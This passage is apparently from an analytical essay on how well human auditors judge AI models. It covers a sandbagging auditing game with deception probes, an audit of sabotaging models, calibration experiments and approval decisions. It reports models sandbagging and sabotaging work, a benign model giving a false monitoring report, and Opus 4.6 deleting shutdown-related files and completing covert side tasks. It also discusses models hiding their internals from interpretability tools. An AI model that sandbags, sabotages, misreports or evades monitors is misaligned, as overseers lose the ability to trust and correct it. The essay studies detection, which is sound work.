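That sentence sounds more certain than the auditors were, since they had given Cedar, the model they recommended, a 25% chance of sandbagging. They may have meant mainly that Cedar looked better than the other four models, about which they were very suspicious. But someone who read only the recommendation would not have known how much doubt remained.

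### Where the wrong confidence came from

The auditors based most of their first-phase verdicts on the effects of varying the prompts. They ran the tests with 16 different added instructions, including a psalm and orders to perform badly, and looked for surprising improvements. They reasoned that irrelevant text shouldn't help a benign model, but might disrupt whatever made a sandbagging model hold back. But benign models often improved as much as sandbagging ones or more. When Taylor and colleagues later compared cases with and without sandbagging, they found no significant difference in how much the prompts helped.

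Maple's improvement at tic-tac-toe especially misled the auditors. It won or drew 5% of its games at first, but 48% after they showed it an example of a successful game. They took this as strong evidence that it had been hiding its ability. However, the opponent always made the same moves in reply, so Maple could succeed by copying the example.

Reading transcripts led to similar mistakes. The auditors had an AI agent compare each model's transcripts with those of a small model they knew to be benign. The agent reported "strong evidence of sandbagging" by Baobab on the science questions. Among other evidence, it cited Baobab's 49.9% accuracy and suggested that the model might have aimed for a score that looked neither too weak nor too strong. A suspicious reader could say the same about almost any middling score. The agent's report was a fluent argument for a false conclusion, like the one-sided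 explanations of wrong answers that Palod and colleagues showed to students.

The auditors also expected the models under test to be more capable than the small benign one. Yew was not, so they treated its ordinary failures, such as repeating commands that had already failed, as suspicious.

The worst overconfidence in the exercise came when experts judged models by their behaviour, without any evidence from inside them. It shows that experts can be very sure and very wrong in that situation, but it is little evidence of whether people misread interpretability tools.

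### A correct reading that the auditors distrusted

The auditors also trained probes to detect deception, using each model's activations when it was told to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person. They then applied the probes during the tests.

Cedar's probe scores were clearly raised across many of the tests, in both a middle layer and the final layer, whether the auditors compared Cedar with its own activations in ordinary conversation or with the small benign model. No other model showed such a consistent pattern. After the exercise, Taylor and colleagues confirmed that Cedar's scores were higher when it was sandbagging than when it was not. So the probe signal was correct, and the auditors saw it during the first phase, but they still gave Cedar 25% because they didn't trust probes enough to rely on them.

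If they had given Cedar 75% instead, their Brier score would have improved from 0.63 to 0.53. That is still much worse than 0.25, because trusting the probe on Cedar would not have corrected the three false accusations.

The probes were not reliable in general either. They raised false alarms on Baobab and made Maple look somewhat suspicious. On Oak, the other sandbagging model, they failed completely. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, a summary of the exercise, says that false positives undermined the auditors' confidence in the probes. Taylor and Bloom, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging [paper]*, an informal commentary, call the probes the most promising method of the first phase "but still problematic".

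### Why they could not tell when to believe the probes

A probe's output is hard to interpret because it is a number for each word or word fragment, with no explanation. The auditors could see that the numbers were high on Cedar, but they could not tell whether the probe had detected deception or something that often accompanies it. Taylor and colleagues think that looking more closely at which words scored high could have given the auditors more confidence in some of the probes, but they doubt it could have justified high confidence.

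The rules may have made this problem worse. For every model they accused, the auditors had to submit evidence, and a referee had to rate it at least 4 out of 7 for legibility. An odd passage in a transcript is easy to show to a referee, whereas a raised probe score needs a lot of explanation. An auditor could therefore reasonably have preferred the transcript even if the probe was the better guide.

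The auditors also lacked a good baseline. A probe score of 2, for example, can't be interpreted without knowing what the same probe gives when the model is being honest. For this comparison, the auditors used a small set of harmless conversations, with questions such as "What is the capital of France?" Maple's scores in the tests looked high by comparison, which added to the suspicion of Maple, although it was benign. When the researchers later used a larger and more varied set of conversations, the difference disappeared.

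More conversations would not fully solve this. A good baseline has to resemble the tests, so that a difference in scores doesn't just reflect a difference in subject. But the model must also be known to be honest in the baseline, and that is harder to be sure of the more the baseline resembles the tests. If the model is deceptive in the baseline conversations too, its test scores will look normal.

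Using another model as the baseline has its own risks. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports a later test of lie detectors in which researchers asked several ordinary models 11 yes/no questions about sandbagging. The test produced six false positives for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the small model that the auditors had used for comparison, and none for three other ordinary models. The method differed from the auditors' probes, but the result suggests that what looks normal depends a lot on the choice of benign model.

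The third difficulty was validating the probes. The auditors tested them on examples held back from training and on 53 invented conversations, only seven of which were plainly benign. They also told the models to underperform and checked whether the probe scores rose as test results fell. Oak's probe scores did not rise, so the auditors correctly ignored its probe. But passing this check only shows that a probe responds to deception on request. It may not respond to a model that underperforms without being told to.

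Even the successful probe tended, for unexplained reasons, to indicate more deception in tic-tac-toe when Cedar played correctly than when it blundered. Noticing this would have given an auditor another reason for doubt, although the probe was right about the model.

Some distrust was therefore reasonable. The auditors' mistake was to be less sceptical of prompting, which also produced false alarms and was no better justified. They also seem to have let their low opinion of probes outweigh the evidence about Cedar. The reading of Cedar held up across tests, layers and baselines, while Oak's probe had failed a specific check, which could have justified more confidence in Cedar's probe than in Oak's. But this is easier to see with hindsight, since nobody knew how often a benign model would show a pattern like Cedar's.

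The auditors did not record a separate credence for each probe reading, so we don't know whether they were more confident in the correct readings than in the false alarms. We do know that they discounted a correct reading.

### Feature labels examined afterwards

The researchers looked at sparse autoencoder features only after they knew which models were sandbagging. Some of the most active features in Cedar and Oak had labels about errors, hedging or refusal, which an auditor might have found suspicious.

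However, the most active feature in an ordinary model during the same tests had the label "The assistant is explaining why it cannot fulfill an unethical request", although the model had not refused anything. An auditor who saw that label on a model under investigation could easily have taken it as a sign of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues remain divided about whether the features would have helped, and Taylor and Bloom say the results left perhaps too much room for personal interpretation. Someone who already knows that a model is sandbagging will also find it easier to see meaning in a label about errors.

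### What changed in the second phase

In the second phase, the auditors trained each of four models on a single correct answer to a test question and measured how much its score on that test rose. Cedar improved so much that they raised their credence that it was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. Maple improved little on most tests, and they lowered their credence for it from 91% to 49%. Both changes were in the right direction, but neither depended on reading the models' internals.

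The auditors did not have time to train Yew, so they left their credence at 95%. Baobab improved by ten percentage points on the science questions. The auditors took this as support for their existing suspicion and left their credence at 92%. But the small benign model had improved by the same amount on one of its tests, so a gain of that size was weak evidence.

Oak is a more worrying case, because new evidence made the auditors less accurate. They lowered their credence that Oak was sandbagging from 93% to 49% after training it on puzzles and programming questions did not improve its hacking results. They had no time to train it on a hacking challenge. When the researchers later did, its score rose by about 35 percentage points. The auditors had treated a negative result from the wrong test as evidence that the model was benign. Barez and colleagues warn of the same error when they ask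 researchers to state how much of a model an analysis covered.

### Credences chosen to win

Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably exaggerated their credences. To win outright, the auditors had to give at least 90% to every sandbagging model and at most 50% to every benign one. An auditor who was 70% sure that a model was sandbagging could not win outright by saying 70%, but might by saying 90%. These rules rewarded auditors for choosing a side, unlike the Brier score, which rewards people for stating what they believe.

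The credences support this. The two teams gave 15 overall credences across the practice round and the two phases. None lies between 50% and 90%, and three are exactly 49%. In the second phase, they gave Maple a 60% chance of sandbagging at tic-tac-toe and Oak a 60% chance of sandbagging on the puzzles, but gave each only 49% overall. A model that sandbagged on any one test counted as a sandbagger, so neither overall credence should have been below 60%. Raising both to 60% would leave the Brier score at 0.45 but reverse both verdicts.

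However, exaggeration doesn't fully explain the poor score in the first phase. If the auditors had really believed 70% wherever they wrote 91% to 95%, their Brier score would have been 0.42. If they had believed only 50%, it would still have been 0.31, because of the 25% they gave Cedar. The rules gave them no reason to go below 50%, which was enough to clear a model, so the 25%, though badly wrong, is probably the closest of the five numbers to what they believed.

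### One team against an opponent

The main exercise had only one team of auditors, which gave a joint credence for each model. A different team might have trusted the probes, and we can't tell from the published numbers whether anyone on this team was inclined to. Taylor and Bloom would have preferred several teams with different methods. They also say the auditors had little time to test their methods beforehand. Some participants briefly misunderstood the rules and thought a model no longer counted as benign if a prompt could improve its score by more than ten points. Anyone who believed that would have had a good reason to take such an improvement as proof that the model wasn't benign.

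The opposing team was also trying to mislead the auditors, so one right verdict in five doesn't indicate how often auditors are right in ordinary work. The task can be much easier, as the practice round shows. But overseers can't assume that a model will be easy to judge, and the team with the harder task was no less confident than the practice team.

### An auditor who made no mistakes

A smaller exercise had a very different result. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, asked one auditor at Anthropic to judge five models in two hours. Three of the models sabotaged the company's work and made no special effort to hide it. The auditor put the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each of these three and below 50% for each of the two benign models. All five verdicts were right, and the Brier score was at most about 0.10.

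An AI agent had first produced about 2,100 transcripts of each model's behaviour, but its summary report and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor found the other two by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. This evidence again came from behaviour, and here the auditor's confidence in it was justified, because the transcripts contained open sabotage and sometimes explicit statements of intent.

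It was also sensible for the auditor to be less confident about the benign models, because they sometimes behaved badly too, and one had given a false report when it was supposed to be monitoring another system. But the auditor made no wrong verdicts, so AUROC2 can't be calculated, and we can't tell from the exercise whether this auditor would have been less confident when wrong.

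## Two experiments in which people judged better when to rely on a machine

Researchers have had some success helping people decide when to rely on a machine. In one study, explanations of an AI's logic made professionals less overconfident. In another, the AI reported how sure it was of each answer, and people did better when its confidence was informative. The participants in these studies priced apartments, judged loans and compared numbers of coloured dots. They did not read a model's activations, so the results only suggest what might be possible for overseers.

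### Explanations that lowered confidence

von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, asked 149 German estate agents to predict the listing prices of four apartments from eight features, such as living space and year of construction. A prediction counted as right if it was within 10% of the real price, and the ten agents with the most right predictions won €50. For each apartment, agents could keep the prediction for themselves or delegate it to an AI without seeing what it would predict. They still had to price the apartments they delegated, so delegating saved no time.

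Before making these decisions, a randomly chosen group saw SHAP charts of how each feature generally affected the AI's predictions. The charts did not explain its predictions for the apartments the agents had to price. Nobody learned how accurate the AI was, and nobody got feedback until the end.

The agents were badly overconfident. Without the charts, they expected to be right 54.2% of the time and were right 10.8% of the time. With the charts, they expected to be right 43.7% of the time and were right 14.4% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 43.3 to 29.3 percentage points (p < .01), mostly because confidence fell. Accuracy did not differ significantly (p = .22).

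This is an improvement in calibration, but each agent gave only one estimate of their accuracy for the whole task, so the experiment can't show whether they knew which of their prices were wrong. A general warning that most people overestimate themselves might have had the same effect.

Agents who saw the charts delegated 54% of the apartments whose features they could see before deciding, compared with 41% in the other group. The average error, counting the AI's predictions for delegated apartments and the agents' own for the rest, was €183,929 with the charts and €335,426 without them. But the AI's average error was €113,524, so the agents would have done even better by delegating everything, and anything that made them delegate more would probably have helped.

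There is some evidence that the agents also chose better which apartments to delegate. Their average error on the apartments they kept was €289,856 with the charts and €477,712 without, and delegating more apartments at random would not change this average. The agents also had to decide whether to delegate one apartment before seeing its features. The charts made no difference to the error on apartments kept in these decisions, so the agents probably hadn't just learned to price apartments better.

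However, agents can reduce their error in euros without insight into their own mistakes. The extra delegation was mostly for apartments in Munich and Berlin. Munich is expensive, so an agent who delegates apartments there avoids some of the largest possible errors in euros, even if their own predictions for Munich are no more likely to miss the 10% target.

### Easy and hard loans

The second experiment recorded confidence in individual cases. People who worked in finance and insurance judged whether borrowers had repaid their loans, half of which had ended in default. The researchers recruited 200 people and analysed the responses of the 152 who had paid attention. For each of 30 loans, participants decided whether to delegate the judgement and rated from 0% to 100% how confident they were that they could predict the outcome. They saw the details of the loan and borrower before deciding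 whether to delegate in 25 of the 30 cases.

Overconfidence fell again, from 11.8 percentage points without explanations to 4.2 with them (p = .018). Delegation rose from 53.5% to 59.1%, and the accuracy of final predictions rose from 63.2% to 66.0% (p = .042). The gain in accuracy seems too large to come from extra delegation alone. The AI was right less than 70% of the time, and people working alone were right about 56% of the time, so delegating another 5.6% of the loans at random would have added less than one percentage point.

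To see whether confidence followed difficulty, von Zahn and colleagues used the results of an earlier group who had judged the same loans without help. They classed a loan as easy if at least 70% of that group had judged it correctly, and as hard otherwise.

| | Easy loans | Hard loans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the earlier group | 80.5% | 46.2% | 34.3 points |
| Confidence without explanations | 69.8% | 67.5% | 2.3 points |
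| Confidence with explanations | 66.2% | 61.0% | 5.2 points |

The explanations lowered confidence more for hard loans than for easy ones (p < .01). This was an improvement, but even with explanations, confidence differed by only 5 points between hard and easy loans, while accuracy differed by 34. People also became more underconfident about the easy loans.

The researchers conclude that explanations "at least partially" improve metacognitive resolution, their term for metacognitive sensitivity. But they compared loans that other people had found easy or hard, whereas AUROC2 compares each person's own right and wrong predictions. People also rated their confidence before making the prediction.

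A rough calculation suggests the change might add little to AUROC2. If individual ratings vary around the averages in the table with a standard deviation of 20 points, and are otherwise unrelated to whether the person is right, AUROC2 would rise from about 0.51 to 0.52. Someone who rated every easy loan higher than every hard one would reach 0.65. The participants may have had further insight into particular predictions, which the researchers could check using the ratings they have.

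### When the explanation contradicts the reader

The effect depended on whether people thought the AI's approach differed from their own. After seeing the explanations, participants rated how similar the two were on a scale from 1 to 7. Among those who answered 6 or 7, confidence hardly changed, apart from a small and uncertain rise for easy loans. Those who answered 5 or less became less confident, especially about hard loans. An abstract of the earlier working paper says the effects "only occur" when the AI's logic differs from the person's, but the published version says "primarily".

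For example, a loan officer might learn that the AI weighs heavily whether an applicant is a new client. If the officer had thought this unimportant, they might begin to doubt their judgement of new clients in particular and delegate those cases to the AI.

This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to see a contradiction. They compared the people who reported low similarity with the whole group that saw no explanations. People who think an AI works differently from them may also be less confident in general.

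An explanation that contradicts an overseer in this way could help, but only if it is right. The SHAP charts summarized a model's real predictions, whereas written descriptions of activations often contain invented claims, which could make an overseer doubt a correct reading. An explanation that matches an overseer's mistaken belief would give no warning. If the auditors in the UK exercise had expected a benign model to be sandbagging and a tool had seemed to confirm it, the tool would have given them no reason to be less confident.

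### An adviser with informative confidence

The AI in those experiments never stated how sure it was. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) tested an AI that did. They showed 110 people three-second animations of dots in four colours and asked which colour had the most dots. One colour had 150 dots and the others had 100 each. After answering and rating their confidence, people saw the AI's answer and its confidence, from 0 to 100, and could change theirs. They then learned the right answer. Each person completed 100 trials.

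The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five AIs, which differed in accuracy and in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The last column of the table shows the accuracy an ideal user would reach if they were right 55% of the time without help, which was the average for all participants.

| AI's accuracy | AI's AUROC2 | People's accuracy before advice | After advice | Ideal user |
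|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 77% |

With the four AIs that were right 66% of the time, people's final accuracy rose from 67% to 78% as the AI's AUROC2 rose from 0.50 to 0.99 (p < .001 for the overall trend). People also reached 78% with the AI that was right only 55% of the time, which was significantly better than they did with any of the more accurate AIs whose AUROC2 was 0.89 or lower.

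### Why a less accurate adviser can be worth more

Suppose a person answering 100 questions alone gets 55% right. One adviser is right on 55 of the questions and reports high confidence on exactly those. The person can follow the adviser on these 55 and use their own judgement on the other 45. If they get 55% of the 45 right, they add about 25 correct answers, for a total of 80.

A second adviser is right on 66 questions but reports the same confidence on all of them, so the person has no way to find the 34 mistakes. The best they can do is follow the adviser every time and get 66 right.

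Real advisers' confidence isn't perfect, so the person needs a threshold. They should follow the AI when its confidence implies a better chance of being right than their own, and otherwise keep their answer. Let h be the person's accuracy, a the AI's accuracy, and s the number of standard deviations between the AI's average confidence when right and when wrong. (The calculation first converts confidence to log odds, so that it can follow a normal distribution.) Li and Steyvers derive the accuracy that this strategy produces:

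final accuracy = h × [a × Φ(r) + (1 − a) × Φ(r + s)] + a × [1 − Φ(r)]

r = [logit(h) − logit(a)] / s − s/2

Here logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), and s is √2 × z(AUROC2). Φ(r) is the share of the AI's right answers that fall below the threshold, and Φ(r + s) is the share of its wrong answers that do. The first part of the formula covers questions where the person keeps their own answer, and the second covers questions where they follow the AI and it is right.

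For the least accurate AI, h and a are both 0.55 and s is 3.29, so r is −1.645. The person follows 95% of the AI's right answers and ignores 95% of its wrong ones:

0.55 × (0.55 × 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.95) + 0.55 × 0.95 = 0.25 + 0.52 = 0.77

The participants came close to these ideal values and slightly exceeded two of them. This is possible because the formula treats the person as equally sure of every answer, whereas real people have some idea of which displays they saw clearly.

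The advantage of informative confidence depends on how well the person can answer without help. If the person in the example knew nothing about the questions, they would get 55 right with the first adviser and 66 with the second, so the more accurate adviser would be better. The formula also assumes that the person does equally well whether the AI is right or wrong. If the person got only 40% right on the 45 questions where the first adviser was wrong, the total would fall from 80 to 73. In the experiment, every display had the same numbers of dots, so there was no obvious set of hard displays on which both the person and the AI would fail. But an overseer and an interpretability tool may well have trouble with the same models.

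In practice, people may rarely have to choose between accuracy and informative confidence. Li and Steyvers compared 102 versions of open language models on a reading test and found that accuracy and AUROC2 were strongly correlated (r = 0.84). Exceptions included three versions of the Llama model with low accuracy and a high AUROC2.

The experiments' results concern the AI's metacognitive sensitivity, not the participants'. Participants recorded their confidence twice on each trial, but the analysis covers only their accuracy. An employer could therefore improve overseers' decisions by giving them tools with informative confidence ratings, even if the overseers became no better at recognizing their own mistakes.

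### Could interpretability tools report their confidence?

Some interpretability tools already produce numbers that look like confidence. A probe's score, for example, measures how much an activation resembles the examples used in training, not the probability that the resulting verdict is right. The auditors in the UK exercise needed further evidence to decide which probe scores to believe.

A tool that writes in English could attach a probability to each claim, such as 90% for "the model expects to be tested" and 40% for "it is concealing this". Developers could then calculate the tool's AUROC2 on models with planted behaviours, where they know which claims are true. A reconstruction score would be a poor substitute because it doesn't rate individual claims.

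Language models write these descriptions, so how well they judge their own answers in other tasks gives some idea of what to expect. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) tested three models that newer ones have since overtaken. The models judged whether sentences were positive or negative, whether they came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted the word "the", and they rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. Each model judged at least 10,000 sentences per task, so the study could estimate M-ratios far more precisely than is possible for a human overseer.

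| Task | Model | d′ | M-ratio | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 2.52 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Deleted "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
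| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the models' confidence reflected much, but not all, of the evidence behind their answers. Servajean and Servajean recommend M-ratio over AUROC2 for comparisons like these, and the two measures can rank results differently. DeepSeek, for example, has a higher AUROC2 on positive and negative sentences than Mistral has on speech and writing, but a lower M-ratio.

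However, someone deciding whether to believe a particular answer needs more than a good M-ratio. On the task with the deleted word, Mistral had an M-ratio of 0.69 but an AUROC2 of only 0.55. Its meta-d′ of 0.86 would correspond to an AUROC2 of about 0.64 with a fine confidence scale, but Mistral used little more than two of the five ratings. A user would therefore have seen almost the same number beside right and wrong answers.

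The formula from the dot experiment gives an idea of how much an adviser's AUROC2 affects accuracy. Suppose a person is right 55% of the time alone and has an adviser that is right 66% of the time. If the adviser's AUROC2 is 0.55, even an ideal user reaches only 66%, no better than always following the adviser. If it is 0.87, the highest value in the table, the ideal user reaches 75%.

Servajean and Servajean also told the models that one of the two answers carried a high risk. GPT-5 became more reluctant to give the risky answer in every task, and the other two models usually did the same. A developer may therefore be able to make an AI auditor more cautious about declaring a model safe by changing its instructions. But this changes the auditor's criterion and would not necessarily help it tell safe models from unsafe ones.

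These results might not carry over to descriptions of activations. The models in this experiment could read the sentences they were judging, but a describer has to interpret a vector, and its training doesn't reward it for recognizing when a claim might be wrong. The researchers say that their experiments do not address hallucinations, in which a model states a falsehood as undisputed fact, and this kind of error matters most in these descriptions.

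Even with a high-AUROC2 tool, overseers would be in a different position from the people who judged the dots. Those participants learned the right answer after every trial, so they could find out how well the AI's confidence predicted its accuracy, and they could also judge the dots themselves. An overseer often has no independent view of what an activation means, so low confidence from the tool would mainly be a reason to use another method. Li and Steyvers similarly suggest consulting another person or AI when the first AI is unsure.

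### Feedback that changed behaviour but not AUROC2

Another option is to train the person. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had 704 people practise arithmetic with fractions. Most of them could ask a language model for hints or complete answers. After each problem, some of these participants read what the researchers call metacognitive feedback, which briefly summarised how they had used the assistant and what this meant for their practice, and gave them something to notice about their own understanding. Everyone then took a six-question test without help.

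The feedback roughly halved the odds that people asked for a complete answer (odds ratio 0.47, 95% interval 0.22 to 1.00). It also raised their odds of answering a test question correctly by about half (odds ratio 1.51, interval 0.98 to 2.33), although this result is less certain. A scoring system that gave fewer points for answers obtained with more help did not significantly affect either outcome.

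Participants also rated their confidence in each test answer, and the researchers calculated AUROC2 separately for each person. The average was 0.75 with feedback and 0.70 with the assistant alone. Across all five groups, averages ranged from 0.70 to 0.76 and did not differ significantly (p = .66). People can therefore learn to rely less on a machine, and do better as a result, without becoming measurably better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The estate agents who delegated more may also have improved without becoming better at this.

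This was an exploratory analysis with only six answers per person. It had to exclude 303 people who got every question right or every question wrong. The two groups that received feedback averaged 0.74 combined, compared with 0.73 for the two groups that had the assistant but no feedback. The 95% interval for the difference extends about 0.06 in either direction, so a small improvement is possible.

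The feedback described how people had used the assistant and did not compare their confidence with their results. Feedback that made this comparison might improve AUROC2, but giving it to overseers would require practice cases in which someone knew whether their readings were right.

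## What confidence is worth when a person must approve a model

Before a developer releases a model, somebody has to approve it, and the evidence that person sees now includes readings of the model's internals. The approver has to turn a degree of confidence into a yes or a no. If that confidence doesn't indicate how likely the readings are to be right, the approver will approve more dangerous models or delay more safe ones for no reason.

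### How readings reach the approver

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes how the company approved the model for release. Specialist teams tested the model for dangerous capabilities and wrote a report, and the separate Alignment Stress Testing team reviewed and criticised it. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer and its CEO then decided which level of safeguards the model needed, and Anthropic released the model with that level of safeguards.

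Readings of Opus 4.6's internals contributed to at least two reassuring conclusions about the model. It sometimes reasoned that it was being tested, which might partly explain its good behaviour. Anthropic judged that this awareness was not hiding important problems, citing its improved tests, its interpretability tools and the model's behaviour in pilot use. In automated tests, the model also tended to delete files about shutting AI systems down. An interpretability analysis suggested that it may have done so because it thought the files were fake, not to protect itself. If either reading was wrong, it made the model look safer than it was.

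Anthropic concluded overall that Opus 4.6 was "very unlikely" to pose a significant risk of catastrophic sabotage. Nobody can calculate a Brier score from that phrase, because it gives no numerical probability. A good outcome would not show that the judgment was sound, either. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the release but argued that the process was breaking down and might not get the next major model right.

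Anthropic rewrote its safety policy later the same month. The changes include published reports on the risks of all its deployed models (Anthropic, 2026). Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors, has been able to request an outside review of these reports. It can also approve the reviewers Anthropic chooses.

People also act on readings after a model is released. Tools that translate activations into text now feed monitors that Anthropic runs on deployed models, although Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. AISI explains that an alert from a monitor can trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review.

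Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, override them and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 14 does not require anyone to approve the release of a general-purpose model.

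Neither Article 14 nor the process for Opus 4.6 requires evidence that the people involved are more confident when they are right, and neither do any of the later policy changes that Anthropic lists. Article 14's rule on automation bias comes closest, but an overseer can know that people trust machines too much without knowing which outputs to doubt.

### The cost of acting on "high"

Suppose an overseer concludes that a model is safe, and this reading has a probability p of being right. Delaying a safe model costs 1 unit, approving a dangerous one costs 5, and delaying a dangerous one costs nothing. The expected cost is 5 × (1 − p) for approving and p for delaying, so approving is cheaper when:

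5 × (1 − p) < p

p > 5/6

If a wrong approval is r times as bad as a needless delay, the overseer should approve only if the reading's chance of being right is above r / (1 + r). When r is 5, that threshold is about 83%.

The counts for tools A and B can show what happens when an employer relies on stated confidence instead. Suppose that all 200 readings with each tool were claims that a model was safe. In that case, each overseer examined 150 safe models and 50 dangerous ones, and mistook all the dangerous ones for safe. The employer approves a model whenever the overseer reports "high" confidence.

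| Rule | Dangerous models approved | Safe models delayed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve on "high" with tool A | 10 | 60 | 110 |
| Approve on "high" with tool B | 38 | 30 | 220 |
| Never approve | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Always approve | 50 | 0 | 250 |

The two overseers are equally accurate, but "high" readings are right 90% of the time with tool A and only 76% with tool B. Because 76% is below the threshold, the employer who relies on tool B would do better to refuse every model.

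An employer who knew this about tool B would stop approving models based on it, and the cost would fall from 220 to 150. Correcting for overconfidence can't reduce the cost further, because none of tool B's ratings identifies a group of readings that are right more than 83% of the time. Tool A lowers the cost to 110 because its "high" ratings do identify such a group. So calibration protects the employer from harm here, but the tool is only worth using if the overseer also has some metacognitive sensitivity.

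### Other cost ratios

The figure of 5 is arbitrary, and the best rule depends on it.

| Cost of a wrong approval | Approve on "high", tool A | Approve on "high", tool B | Never approve | Always approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 68 | 150 | 50 |
| 3 | 90 | 144 | 150 | 150 |
| 5 | 110 | 220 | 150 | 250 |
| 9 | 150 | 372 | 150 | 450 |
| 20 | 260 | 790 | 150 | 1,000 |

If approving a bad model and rejecting a good one are equally bad, the employer should approve more than just the models an overseer is highly confident about. If wrongly approving a model is 20 times as bad as wrongly rejecting one, even tool A's "high" confidence readings aren't reliable enough to justify approval.

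A short formula gives the exact limits. It uses odds, so 150 safe models and 50 dangerous ones are odds of 3 to 1 that a model is safe:

odds after a "high" reading = odds before × (type 2 hit rate / type 2 false-alarm rate)

Here a reading is right when the model is safe, so the fraction is 0.60/0.20, or 3, for tool A and 0.80/0.76, or about 1.05, for tool B. A "high" reading therefore raises the odds that the model is safe from 3:1 to 9:1 with tool A, but only to about 3.2:1 with tool B.

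The employer should approve when these odds exceed the cost ratio. With tool B, even the "low" readings have odds of 2.5 to 1, so the employer should approve everything at ratios below 2.5 and nothing at ratios above 3.2. Tool B's ratings therefore change the best decision only at ratios between 2.5 and 3.2, whereas tool A's change it at ratios between 0.8 and 9.

The people who choose the ratio may not suffer both kinds of harm. A delay mostly hurts the developer, which loses sales and falls behind competitors, but the public may suffer much of the harm from a dangerous model. If so, the developer has a reason to approve models with less confidence than the public would want.

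### When dangerous models are rare

Suppose one model in 100 is dangerous, rather than one in four as in the example, and the overseers' hit and false-alarm rates stay the same. The odds that a model is safe are 99 to 1 before anyone reads its internals and still 26 to 1 after a "low" reading with tool A. Those odds exceed the cost ratio of 5, so the employer should approve every model. For 1,000 models, approving all of them costs 50, while approving only on "high" with tool A costs 406, because 396 safe models wait.

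Informative confidence is therefore useless if the danger is both rare and fairly mild. But the rare outcomes that worry people most in AI are extremely harmful, so a ratio of 5 is probably far too low. At a ratio of 200, approving on "high" gives a loss of 796 with tool A and 1,718 with tool B. Never approving gives a loss of 990, and always approving gives 2,000. The ranking is the same as in the first example.

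When a wrong approval is far worse than a needless delay, it is hard to show that anyone's confidence is good enough to justify approving a model. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous and a wrong approval is 1,000 times as bad as a needless delay. The odds that a model is safe start at 9 to 1 and must exceed 1,000 to 1 to justify approval, so an overseer's high confidence that it is safe has to multiply them by more than 111. An overseer who has high confidence in 60% of safe models could then have it in no more than 0.54% of dangerous ones. To establish this at the usual 95% level, the overseer would have to examine about 550 dangerous models without once being highly confident that one was safe. The auditing benchmark that Sheshadri and colleagues built has 56 models in total.

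### Why a clean reading says less than a finding

An approver usually sees a clean reading, meaning that the auditors looked for a problem and found none. Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, is fairly optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned, but thinks that "failure to do so tells us little". Current tools miss things, and a capable model might learn to arrange its internals so that the tools can't read them. Nobody knows how much of a model people would have to understand to rule out deception, whether 90% or 99.99%.

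Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and a tool finds evidence of danger in 30% of dangerous models and 1% of safe ones. If it finds something, the probability that the model is dangerous rises from 10% to 77%. If it finds nothing, the probability falls only to 7.3%, which is odds of about 13 to 1 that the model is safe. An approver who considers approving a dangerous model 20 times as bad as refusing a safe one needs odds of at least 20 to 1, so they should refuse the model before the reading and still refuse it if the tool finds nothing.

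The asymmetry depends on these two rates. If the tool raised false alarms on 15% of safe models, a finding would increase the probability of danger only to 18%. False alarms are a real problem. The auditors in the UK sandbagging exercise accused all three benign models, though mostly because of the models' behaviour. A clean reading would be strong evidence of safety if the tool missed very little. With a miss rate of 5% and false alarms on 1% of safe models, a clean reading would raise the odds of safety from 9 to 1 to about 178 to 1. So Nanda's claim applies to current tools, and better ones could make it false.

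One commenter on the post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out anything hidden in the rest. Another replied that existing explanations account for perhaps 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models that researchers have tried to explain. A third thought that approvers don't need a complete search, because a nearly aligned model will either help make its successors more aligned or deceive its developers more and more. Approvers would then only have to find out whether deception was high and rising or low and falling. That is easier to measure, but it assumes that these are the only two paths. The tool must also stay equally sensitive from one model to the next, because measured deception would also fall if the tool became worse at detecting it.

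A clean result is weaker evidence if the model is good at hiding things, and there is some reason to worry that Opus 4.6 is. When Anthropic explicitly told it to complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention, it did so much better than earlier models. Opus 4.6 also did slightly worse on two tests of dangerous knowledge as its training went on, for reasons Anthropic could not explain. Anthropic did not believe the model was sandbagging, and may well have been right, but it was again relying on not having found evidence.

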